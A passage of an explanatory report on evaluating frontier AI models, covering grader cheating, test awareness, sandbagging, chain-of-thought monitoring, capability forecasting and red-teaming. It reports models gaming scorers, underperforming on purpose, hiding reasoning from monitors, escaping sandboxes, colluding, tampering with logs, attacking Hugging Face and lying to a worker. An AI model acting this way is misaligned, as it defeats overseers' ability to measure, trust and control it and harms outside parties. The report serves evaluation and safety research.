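METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Its standard rule counts cheating as failure, which gives no credit for tasks the model could also have solved honestly. Counting cheating as success treats finding the answer as equivalent to working it out, and the resulting estimate of 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Excluding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, and the top of that estimate's interval is more than five years of full-time work. Excluding them probably also overstates the model's ability, if models cheat more on tasks they cannot solve.

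METR therefore relied instead on the long-term trend and OpenAI's results on other benchmarks, which suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. METR concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement.

The scoring rule had mattered much less in November 2025, when METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR used another model as a monitor to screen 385 runs for cheating. It flagged 27, and staff judged 14 of those to be real cheating. Counting the 14 as failures reduced the time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. The monitor had caught 95% of known examples of cheating by other models, but that figure may not apply to new methods. People had to check the flagged runs because about half were false alarms.

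The wording of a task can affect how often a model breaks the rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes simulated hacking tasks from AISI in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it.

Evaluators should therefore settle these points before the first run:

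- what counts as cheating, and how the instructions tell the model so;
- which monitor screens the runs, and who reviews the flagged ones;
- which scoring rule gives the main result, with the results of the other two reported next to it;
- what to do when a model finds a loophole, ideally repairing the task and running it again.

If a model is below the threshold under one rule and above it under another, the result is inconclusive. In a cybersecurity assessment, cheating may itself be evidence of a dangerous ability, because breaking into a grader takes some of the same skills as breaking into other software.

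### Recognising the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test. The simplest way to measure it is to count how often the model mentions a test in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts or answers.

Models can become more aware of being tested without any safety training. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Apollo Research with OpenAI, 2025) includes an experimental OpenAI training run that aimed only to improve capabilities. During that run, the rate of stated awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%.

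The study also found that awareness changes behaviour. The rate of covert misbehaviour changed when the researchers inserted remarks such as "This might be an alignment test" into models' reasoning, or removed them. The study's main result was that a new training method reduced covert misbehaviour by OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%, but o3 also mentioned tests about twice as often afterwards. The researchers thought this probably explained part of the improvement, and OpenAI warned that awareness might confound the results.

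Stated awareness of being tested was far more common in GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's system card, Apollo Research found it in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high reasoning level, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum level, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Because of this awareness and because it had only three days for testing, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour it saw to be substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess another frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned tests so often.

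More realistic tests can reduce the problem. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work and had Astra continue them with simulated tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. OpenAI also asked a judge model to pick the real run from pairs of real and simulated runs. The judge picked Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart.

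Evaluators can also look separately at runs where the model did not mention being tested. When OpenAI did this, Astra had about 57% fewer serious violations than Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks. This result is reassuring only if models usually mention a test when they recognise one.

Heidari and colleagues give reason to doubt that. They studied six open models with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In every model, a probe could tell test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. Yet a judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's responses, and the prompts the probe rated as most test-like were hardly more likely to produce a remark about testing. Models may therefore often recognise tests without saying so. But the probes may also have picked up differences in style between benchmark questions and ordinary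 chats, which would not require awareness. Given this uncertainty, it is safest to treat the rate of stated awareness as a rough lower bound.

Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better, because a model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may be careless. In AISI's hacking tasks, Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and AISI could not tell how much this influenced the attacks. In earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated and then exceeded their instructions. A developer therefore cannot dismiss bad behaviour in a test just because the model suspected a simulation.

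In a capability test, a model's awareness that it is being tested is a problem mainly if the model responds by holding back. A model that recognises a mathematics test and solves the problems can still do the mathematics.

### Holding back

Nearly all the evidence on sandbagging comes from models that people instructed or trained to underperform. This evidence shows whether models can underperform deliberately and whether evaluators can catch them, but not how often models do it unprompted. When OpenAI told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to underperform on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, both reduced their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%.

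Evidence of unprompted sandbagging is much harder to find. *White Box Control at UK AISI* reports that AISI staff searched the institute's past test runs for overt signs of it and found only some evaluation awareness and some "soft refusals". In a soft refusal, a model gives an unhelpful answer without openly refusing.

Evaluators can correct for refusals once they identify them. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to get a conservative upper bound. On 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, above the 80% expert level that OpenAI uses as an indicative threshold.

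Sandbagging is harder to correct for because the model's answers look like honest mistakes. In November 2025, METR searched some of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning for sandbagging, using a monitor that had caught 79% of artificial examples. The monitor flagged seven runs, all false alarms. But only 31 of the runs were attempts at AI research tasks. If those runs were independent and the monitor misses 21% of real cases, sandbagging could still occur in up to about 12% of such runs, at 95% confidence. METR drew no confident conclusion from such a small sample.

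METR also asked OpenAI for written assurances. OpenAI stated that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, that it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that the results fitted the trend expected from the model's training compute. METR did not verify these statements independently.

### AISI's exercise in detecting sandbagging

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators could tell which models were sandbagging. One team at AISI prepared five models. It trained two to do worse on certain tests unless the input contained a hidden password, while the other three did not sandbag. To mislead the evaluators, the team also gave some models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages.

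A second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, but classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models, and the only model it judged fit for deployment was a sandbagger that had learned to imitate a weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the team classified two of the five correctly.

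Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct demonstration from the test restored a sandbagging model's full performance. However, some honest models also improved, so a higher score after training does not prove that a model was holding back. A developer deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold can use the higher score either way. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* explains that detection still matters because sandbagging could be a sign of other deceptive behaviour.

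This remedy did not work on the model that underperformed only on hacking tasks when the training used a different test. Outside evaluators often cannot train the models they test, and perfect demonstrations are hard to write for open-ended tasks. The exercise included only two difficult sandbagging models, both built from the same original model, so it cannot provide a reliable success rate.

Real sandbagging might also differ from the behaviour of the password-locked models. Taylor and colleagues think a model that had to reason about when to underperform might be easier to catch, because its reasoning could reveal the plan. But it might also resist training in a way the password-locked models did not.

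### Reading the model's reasoning

A wrong answer looks the same whether the model lacked the ability or failed on purpose, but the chain of thought can reveal which happened. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read it generally did much better than those given only the model's actions. This works only if the model writes down the relevant reasoning. If a developer penalises a model for incriminating reasoning, the model may learn to leave it out. Gizmodo notes that OpenAI researchers co-authored a 2025 paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile".

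OpenAI reported that Astra's chain of thought was substantially less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's, mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes nothing at all. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length, much of the gap disappeared, although a difference remained on a few tests.

Astra can also do more than Sol without writing its reasoning down. When models had to answer competition mathematics problems immediately, AISI measured a time horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol, although Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

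Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave models instructions about the style or content of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the chain of thought was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI is still investigating why, but is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning during training.

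This control made sandbagging much harder to detect. OpenAI told both models to underperform on WMDP and avoid detection. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, the company would "likely be unable to catch it reliably".

These results mostly show what Astra can do when told to evade a monitor. In the same WMDP test, Astra did not hide its sandbagging when OpenAI merely mentioned that a monitor would read its reasoning. But in another test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system and mentioned the monitor without asking Astra to hide anything. Astra wrote much less, and the monitor missed some attacks. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every successful attack.

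When OpenAI asked Astra to solve hard mathematics problems secretly during other work, a monitor that saw everything always detected it. Evasion may therefore be largely limited to tasks that need little written reasoning, but these include deliberately giving a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question.

Outside evaluators need access to the full chain of thought, because summaries may not be enough. In AISI's tests, up to 80% of Astra's reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated hacking tasks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) argues that developers also need ways to audit models without relying on their written reasoning.

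The decline also makes a clean record harder to interpret. In June 2026, METR considered it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's overt misbehaviour, but warned that if later models misbehaved much less, they might have learned to avoid detection. In September, OpenAI reported that Sol had attacked decoys planted in very hard hacking tasks in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. Monitors that can see a model's actions catch such attacks reliably, so Astra probably behaved better in that test, but it is less certain that it would behave as well outside a test.

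### Whether capability tests are still useful

A sceptic could argue that these findings invalidate capability tests, which developers often use to show that a model cannot do something dangerous. If a model can recognise a test and fail on purpose without leaving evidence, a low score could mean that the model either lacks the ability or is hiding it. Running more tasks of the same kind would not show which is true.

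One reply is that a flawed test can still show that a model has a capability, because one genuine success is enough, whether or not the model knew about the test. OpenAI's finding that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity therefore does not depend on Astra having tried its hardest on other tests. Cheating can produce a false pass, but reviewers can check how the model got its result.

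A low score may still mean that the model held back, and how serious this doubt is depends on the ability. A model would find it hard to hide skill at programming, because developers train it directly on such work and customers use it every day. METR knew of no case in which systems similar to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had tried to hide general programming or machine-learning ability. For rarely used abilities, such as designing a pathogen, evaluators have much less evidence from ordinary use to compare with a test score. A low score is then far more convincing if it stays low after they train the model on correct solutions. Evaluators who cannot do that should state that their conclusion assumes the model was not holding back.

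## Predicting sudden gains in capability before they appear

An assessment describes a model that already exists, but developers would also like to know, before they spend months training the next one, whether it will be able to do something dangerous that the current one cannot. They can use much smaller models to forecast its training loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token in a text and falls steadily as developers add compute. Scores on particular tasks are much harder to forecast.

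Emergent abilities, which larger models have and smaller ones lack, are the hardest to predict. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) includes a curve of how GPT-3 models of different sizes scored on simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers. Scores stayed near zero as training compute grew through several powers of ten, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² floating-point operations (FLOPs, the individual calculations of training), in a model with 13 billion weights. Anyone extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted a near-zero score for that model.

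A flat curve can also lead people to misjudge why a model fails. On Word in Context, a test of word meanings, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when shown one example. Its developers suspected that the type of network was the cause and suggested trying another. PaLM, a much larger Google model of the same general type, later scored above chance.

Better training data can make an ability emerge with less training compute, so a compute limit that was safe for an older series of models may not be safe for a new one.

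### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. If the loss falls smoothly as models grow, the chance of getting a single token right, *p* = e^(−loss), rises smoothly as well. But suppose an answer counts only if all of its *k* tokens are right. If errors are independent, the chance of success is *p* multiplied by itself *k* times, or *p*ᵏ. The same calculation applies to a task with ten steps that all have to succeed:

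| Chance of success at each step | Average number of correct steps | Chance that all ten succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

Between the second row and the fourth, the average number of correct steps rises only from 8 to 9.5, while the success rate for the whole task rises from 11% to 60%.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on the arithmetic results. When they required the exact answer, the GPT-3 family's scores on longer sums jumped. When they counted wrong digits in the same answers, the scores improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest models turned out to be better than chance. They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and found that over 92% of its reported emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules. One rule demands an exact match,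 and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the right option first. (That share is less striking if most of the tasks used those rules anyway.)

A sudden jump in capability can still be harmful even if all-or-nothing scoring explains it. If an attack fails when any one of its ten steps fails, the risk depends on the success rate of the whole attack. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) make this point about policy questions in general in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, since the measure of interest may itself be all-or-nothing.

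The formula suggests forecasting success on the whole task by measuring each step separately and multiplying the results. Using the average success rate across steps can give a badly wrong forecast. If a model always manages nine steps and never manages the tenth, its average is 90% and the formula gives 35%, but its true success rate is zero. When a later model learns the missing step, the rate jumps to 100%.

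An agent that notices its mistakes can also do much better than the formula implies. If each step has an 80% chance of success and the agent can retry a failed step once, its chance of passing each step rises to 96% and its chance of completing all ten rises from 11% to 66%, although it is no better at any single attempt. A modest improvement in an agent's ability to check its own work could therefore cause a large jump in its success rate on long tasks.

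### Evidence that some jumps remain

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same mixture of text and compared their loss with their scores on 12 tests. On eight tests, scores improved from the beginning. On the other four, which included MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and GSM8K, the models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved.

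When the researchers repeated the analysis for MMLU and a Chinese exam set using smoother measures, such as the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, the threshold remained. Snell and colleagues also found a jump on MMLU under a smooth measure, so the scoring rule cannot explain every case.

Du and colleagues found that models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. A developer who has seen an ability appear at a certain loss can therefore predict when other models in the series will gain it. The method gives no threshold for a task that every model has failed so far. Loss also isn't comparable between models trained on different text or with different tokenizers.

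Chance may also contribute to sudden gains. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes a finding by Zhao and colleagues that models of the same size can either solve a task reliably or fail it entirely, depending on the random initial values of their weights. Larger models succeed more often, so the average over many training runs may rise smoothly with size even though individual runs jump. That average is of little use to a developer that can afford only one full-size run, because it doesn't show whether that run will succeed.

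Other researchers doubt that curves for individual tasks are reliable. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites several studies, including later work by Schaeffer, that found forecasts of task scores to be much noisier than forecasts of loss. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) note that some tasks improve with scale while others level off or get worse, so no single type of curve fits them all. They instead trained a neural network to make the forecasts. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves. Both errors are small for most purposes, but an average over many tasks can hide a large error on one of them.

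### Getting a signal from models that fail

Forecasters need a measurement that changes before the final score does. The best method depends on what current models can do and what evaluators have available.

| Situation | Method |
|---|---|
| Models complete some steps but not the whole task | Give partial credit for each step |
| Models succeed very rarely, and attempts are cheap | Make thousands of attempts |
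| Models fail, but evaluators have a worked solution | Reveal part of the solution |
| Models fail, but evaluators have many example tasks | Fine-tune the models on the examples |
| A new checkpoint exists, but the full test is expensive | Predict its result from easier tests |

Giving partial credit is often the simplest way to detect progress towards a capability before it appears. On AISI's simulated network attack, Claude Opus 4.6 completed half of the steps on average, but a pass-or-fail score would have given it zero, the same as a model that could not start.

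Repeated attempts can find a success rate that a normal test would miss. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, 100 attempts will produce no success about 90% of the time, but 10,000 attempts will produce about ten successes on average. On a task with ten independent, equally difficult steps, a success rate of 0.1% corresponds to about 50% per step. If the next model reached 80% per step, it would complete the task about 11% of the time. The method suits short tasks with automatic grading, since 10,000 long hacking runs with GPT-6 Astra would cost at least $5 million.

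### Giving the model hints

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, make a test easier by degrees until even small models score above zero. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Write a worked solution for each problem, without stating the final answer.
2. Test several small models repeatedly, revealing more of the solution each time, from none of it to all of it.
3. Fit one S-shaped curve to all the results, with model size and the amount of help both raising the score.
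4. Use the curve to predict the score of a larger model with no help.

Two versions revealed the solution, one from the beginning and the other with random words hidden. A third version had no written hint and instead combined the small model's choice of each token with that of a stronger model.

Using models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs, the third version reportedly predicted the GSM8K score of a model trained with 1,000 times as much compute to within 3 percentage points. The true score was 25.9%, and a standard curve fitted to the same small models missed it by 13 points. Across GSM8K and two harder tests, one of competition mathematics and one of expert questions, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

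For safety work, a method must also avoid predicting abilities that never arrive. Such false alarms could occur in series of models that all scored zero, but the study leaves these series out of its main results and reports them in an appendix. The models it tested were also far smaller than those at the frontier.

Van Adrichem and colleagues think hints could help forecast performance on long agent tasks, but did not test this. Evaluators could try it on a simulated network attack by starting the agent with the first 10 or 20 steps already done. If each new model needs fewer steps done for it to finish the attack, a model that needs none may come soon.

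### Fine-tuning weaker models

Snell and colleagues noticed that training a model on examples of a task makes the ability appear at a higher loss, and so in a weaker model. The more examples they used, the earlier it appeared. Their forecast runs this shift backwards:

1. Collect checkpoints from the training of a model that still fails the task, and record the loss of each.
2. Fine-tune copies of each checkpoint on different numbers of examples, including the smallest number that has any effect (often a few hundred).
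3. For each number of examples, find the loss at which scores begin to rise above chance.
4. Fit a curve to these points and extend it down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

The curve is E = *k*(log D)^α + C, where E is the loss at which the ability appears and D is the number of examples. The researchers estimated *k*, α and C from checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked the curve's predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion.

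On all four tests, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value, but a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in model size. In a separate forecast for Llama 2 on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, the researchers expected the ability to appear at a loss about 0.15 below that of the largest model. They estimated that reaching that loss would take a model of about 325 billion weights, compared with 70 billion for the largest that existed, though nobody has been able to check this forecast.

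The researchers also left out the later checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked. On MMLU, the method could predict the ability from models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to show it. The figures were 3.9 times for GSM8K, 2.3 for a grammar test and 1.9 for a test of common sense. OpenAI had forecast some of GPT-4's abilities from models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute, but the smaller models already had those abilities to some degree.

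A warning at a quarter of the compute would cover one increase in training compute of the size METR considered in its 2024 protocol, but it might not cover the jump to a new generation of models. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may work less well on agent tasks, which combine many skills.

### Predicting hard tests from easy ones

Outside evaluators rarely have a developer's series of small models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead uses public models from many developers. Across 77 models from 21 families, three underlying factors accounted for about 97% of the variation in scores on standard tests. The first, a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80%. The paper then fits an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score on a harder task from the three factors.

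The researchers fitted the curve to 47 weaker models and tested it on 30 stronger ones. On four tasks from Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities, it predicted the stronger models' results much better than training compute did. The researchers also published their formulas in advance, and these predicted the results of 20 models released later, including the largest Llama 3.1, well. In another test, the method used weaker models to predict GPT-4's overall scores on two sets of agent tasks, although on one set GPT-4 was the only model held back for checking.

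This method predicts a model's score on the hard task from its scores on the easy ones, so the model or an early checkpoint of it has to exist. To forecast an untrained model's performance, evaluators first have to predict its scores on the easy tasks from compute, which adds another source of error. The method is therefore best for screening. After a day of standard tests, evaluators can estimate whether a new checkpoint is likely to do well on a test that takes weeks.

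It could also miss a model with an unusual profile, such as one trained heavily on hacking but not on the subjects of the standard tests.

A more speculative approach looks for warning signs inside the network. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small language models with identical settings and watched for an internal component that comes before the ability to continue a repeated pattern. This sign predicted almost perfectly which models would gain the ability first, typically with about 15% of training still to go before the ability appeared. In another test, the same sign gave a false alarm in all ten runs where the ability could not develop, while a stricter rule requiring a combination of signs gave none. To use this method on a dangerous ability, developers would first have to find what comes before that ability in a far larger network.

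### Models trained heavily by reinforcement learning

Most of this evidence concerns pre-training, but recent frontier models owe much of their skill to reinforcement learning, which can change a model's scores without changing its pre-training compute. *Prescriptive Scaling* notes that models with similar compute can therefore differ widely, so it estimates the upper edge of what models reach at each level of compute rather than the average. The upper edge is also more useful to a cautious developer.

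Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, give the most detailed evidence that reinforcement learning can be predictable. They fitted this curve to the share of mathematics problems that a model solved during training:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here R is the score after compute C, R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, M is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B is the steepness of the curve. Using the first 50,000 hours of chip time, the researchers closely predicted the score at 100,000 hours. For a larger model, they used the first 16,000 hours to predict the score at 45,000.

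These forecasts reach only two to three times as far as the data. They also hold for a fixed model and stable training methods, and the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. A developer could use such a curve to predict further progress in mathematics, but not to predict whether the same training will suddenly make the model better at hacking.

*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports similar success with mathematics. The researchers predicted the rest of a training run from its first 30%. A curve they fitted to models of up to 32 billion weights also matched a model of 72 billion, but they had first adjusted two values to fit the larger model, so the match was only partly a forecast.

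A curve that fits past scores well can still forecast later ones badly. Suppose a model scores 20%, 30% and 40% after one, two and four units of compute. A straight line that gains 10 points per doubling of compute fits these scores perfectly. Khatri and colleagues' curve also fits them perfectly, with a starting score of zero, a ceiling of 60%, M = 2 and B = 1.

| Compute | Straight line | S-shaped curve |
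|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 40% | 40% |
| 8 | 50% | 48% |
| 32 | 70% | 56% |

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found this problem in real training runs. Both types of curve fitted the early results well, but the better predictor of later results varied across runs and tests. The average of five tests was also smoother than some of the individual results. Developers should therefore forecast each dangerous ability separately, fit both curves, and plan for the higher one.

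### Leading indicators during training

Because long-range forecasts are unreliable, developers also need frequent measurements while a model is training. The Frontier Model Forum calls these "leading indicators", tests that take few resources to run and show which models need a fuller assessment. Some developers have begun to display them on live dashboards, although this is not yet established practice. The Forum mentions loss and similar measures, ordinary benchmarks that the new model will not saturate, and harder tasks with partial credit. The best indicator may differ between training runs.

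A practical set for each dangerous ability would include:

- the loss on a fixed set of relevant text, which must stay the same from one checkpoint to the next;
- the success rate at each step of a few tasks near the threshold;
- the success rate on the same tasks with hints, for as long as the model fails without them;
- the results of individual tests, as well as their average.

Hints also make it cheaper to rank models. In van Adrichem and colleagues' tests, one attempt per problem with hints ranked very similar models as accurately as five attempts without hints.

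The Forum advises developers to look for significant departures from historical patterns, but does not say how large a departure must be to count as significant. Developers can judge this by recording how far past forecasts missed. Suppose the trend predicts a score of 31% for the next checkpoint, and the errors in earlier forecasts had a standard deviation of 2 points. A score of 33% is unremarkable, while 38% is 3.5 standard deviations above the forecast.

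The limit should depend on the number of indicators. With 20 independent indicators and a limit of two standard deviations, about one on average would cross it by chance at each checkpoint. With a limit of three, a chance crossing would occur at about one checkpoint in 19. Evaluators could repeat any measurement that crosses the lower limit and investigate any that crosses the higher one.

Before treating an unexpectedly high score as a real gain, evaluators should rule out leaked answers, cheating and changes to the harness. If further tests confirm a dangerous ability, the Forum suggests stronger security for the rest of the training run, tighter access controls, or more safeguards before anyone in the company uses the model.

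A model can also reach a threshold while staying on the predicted trend. If its success rate per step rises from 80% to 90%, exactly as forecast, its chance of completing a ten-step attack roughly triples. At each checkpoint, evaluators should therefore also calculate the success rate that the forecast implies for the whole task and compare it with the threshold.

Unexpectedly low scores also need investigation. The Forum gives two possible reasons for them, a fault in the test setup and deliberate underperformance by the model (sandbagging). Evaluators can check for a fault by running an older checkpoint through the same setup. If its score has also fallen, the setup is probably at fault. If only the new checkpoint scores badly, they should check for refusals, formatting errors and sandbagging before treating the score as evidence that the model is safe. The decline may also be real, since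 some abilities get worse as training continues.

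## Searching for behaviour that no test was written for

Forecasts and planned tests both start from a list of things to look for, so they can miss worrying behaviour that nobody has listed. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions a user who told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to cover monitoring notifications too and disabled security alerts. A test for this is easy to write now, but few people would have thought to write one beforehand.

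OpenAI often builds a fixed test after it has found a problem. These tests can show whether an old problem has returned, or whether a new model has less of it. To find new problems, evaluators need methods that can detect behaviour they were not looking for.

### Narrow training with broad effects

A problem can appear far from where a developer would look for it. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on insecure code, and the models then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. "Emergent" here refers to unexpected behaviour, since the models needed no new ability to misbehave.

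A developer who had trained a model on such data would retest its programming ability and might find the security flaws, but a programming test would not show how the model now answers questions on other subjects.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the effect after training on incorrect answers in many fields other than code, during reinforcement learning, and in models that had never had safety training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes it as broad but uneven across test questions, so a short list of questions could miss it by chance.

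These results show that evaluators cannot work out what to retest from the subject of the new training data alone. The researchers chose harmful data on purpose, so the results are not evidence of how often ordinary training has such side effects.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents on a hacking test called ExploitGym. About 1,200 agents worked in separate sandboxes and were supposed to have no contact with each other, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI's models broke out of the test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, and about 700 agents joined an attack that reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for open AI models and datasets.

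Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the agents developed a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours, then worked together for days on ways to make the scorer accept cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

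noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that METR concluded the agents' main motive was to understand how the scorer worked. On that reading, the agents were still trying to do well on the test, and the attack was an extreme form of the cheating that evaluators already screen for. Nobody had planned for the scale of the attack or the cooperation between agents. A hacking test's score measures how many tasks the agents solved, so evaluators could not tell from it that the agents had contacted each other or attacked an outside company.

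OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, Business Today reported. OpenAI already knew about the attack before this test, so the result is weaker evidence of how the system would handle a new kind of incident. A live case in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet through a misconfiguration, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

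### Experts who try to break the model

Red-teaming is the oldest way of looking for unexpected behaviour. Experts try misleading instructions, role-play and repeated questioning, and unlike a fixed test, they can change direction as soon as they notice something odd. This kind of exploratory work revealed GPT-4's lie to the TaskRabbit worker.

A thorough red team would typically:

1. start with a broad concern, such as an agent exceeding its permissions, and a model with reduced safeguards;
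2. explore freely and write down anything surprising, even if it seems harmless;
3. try variations of each surprise to find out what causes it;
4. pass the best examples to people who can measure how often they occur.

The last step is necessary because red-teaming doesn't measure how often a behaviour occurs. An expert who finds one alarming conversation after 300 attempts can't conclude that the behaviour occurs in 1 of every 300 conversations, because the attempts were not a random sample.

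Experts also rely on their experience to decide where to look, and a developer's own staff may share the same assumptions about their model, so outsiders can help. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house tests on each other's public models, as Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Finding enough time for testing is harder. Apollo Research had only three days with GPT-6 Astra, which is very little for an open-ended search.

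### One model inventing tasks for another

A model can propose tasks far faster than people can. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, had one model, the "scientist", explore the abilities of another, the "subject". The procedure is a loop:

1. Keep an archive of tasks, starting with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting.
2. Show the scientist a random selection from the archive and ask for an interesting new type of task, written as a program with instructions and a scoring rule.
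3. Discard the proposal if it is too similar to the closest tasks in the archive.
4. Have the subject try the task several times. Record it as an ability if the subject succeeds consistently, and as a failure if it consistently fails.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new types of task in 25 groups, at about $0.10 per task. Some results were surprising. For example, GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues, but when told to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat", it did not make the replacement.

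The search was far from complete after 5,000 rounds, when about 20% of proposals still counted as new. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as the scientist instead, it found 2,873 types of task for the same subject, many of them stranger, such as designing a language for a species that navigates by echoes. The results therefore depend heavily on which model acts as the scientist, and Lu and colleagues recommend using several.

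Human reviewers considered 92.2% of the tasks in a sample clear and valid. They mostly agreed with the automatic judge's marks, but the judge was slightly too generous and least reliable on very difficult tasks. One of the paper's examples of success looks doubtful. GPT-4o had to identify an object from three views, but the front view seems to be 7 units tall and the side view only 5. GPT-4o called the object a pyramid that was 3 units high and also 5 units high in total.

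This weakness matters most for dangerous abilities. If the subject can do something the scientist does not understand, the scientist may never propose a task that tests it, or may mark the answer wrongly. The experiments also used only text tasks with one prompt and one answer, so they could not reveal misbehaviour that develops over a long task.

### Conversations that go wrong gradually

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) criticises single-prompt tests for the same reason. People often get harmful information out of a model by escalating gradually, so a good answer to the first message is weak evidence of how the model will answer the fifth. Business Standard describes the paper's example of a user who plans a romance scam while pretending to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question could be innocent, but together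 they show an intention to target vulnerable people.

Anthropic recommends having a second model play the user and respond to the tested model. A judge then marks the whole conversation, which fails if the tested model gives an inappropriate response at any point. This rule makes longer conversations harder to pass. If a model had an independent 2% chance of failing at each turn, it would fail 2% of one-turn conversations and 18% of ten-turn ones. Evaluators who compare models this way need to use the same number of turns for each.

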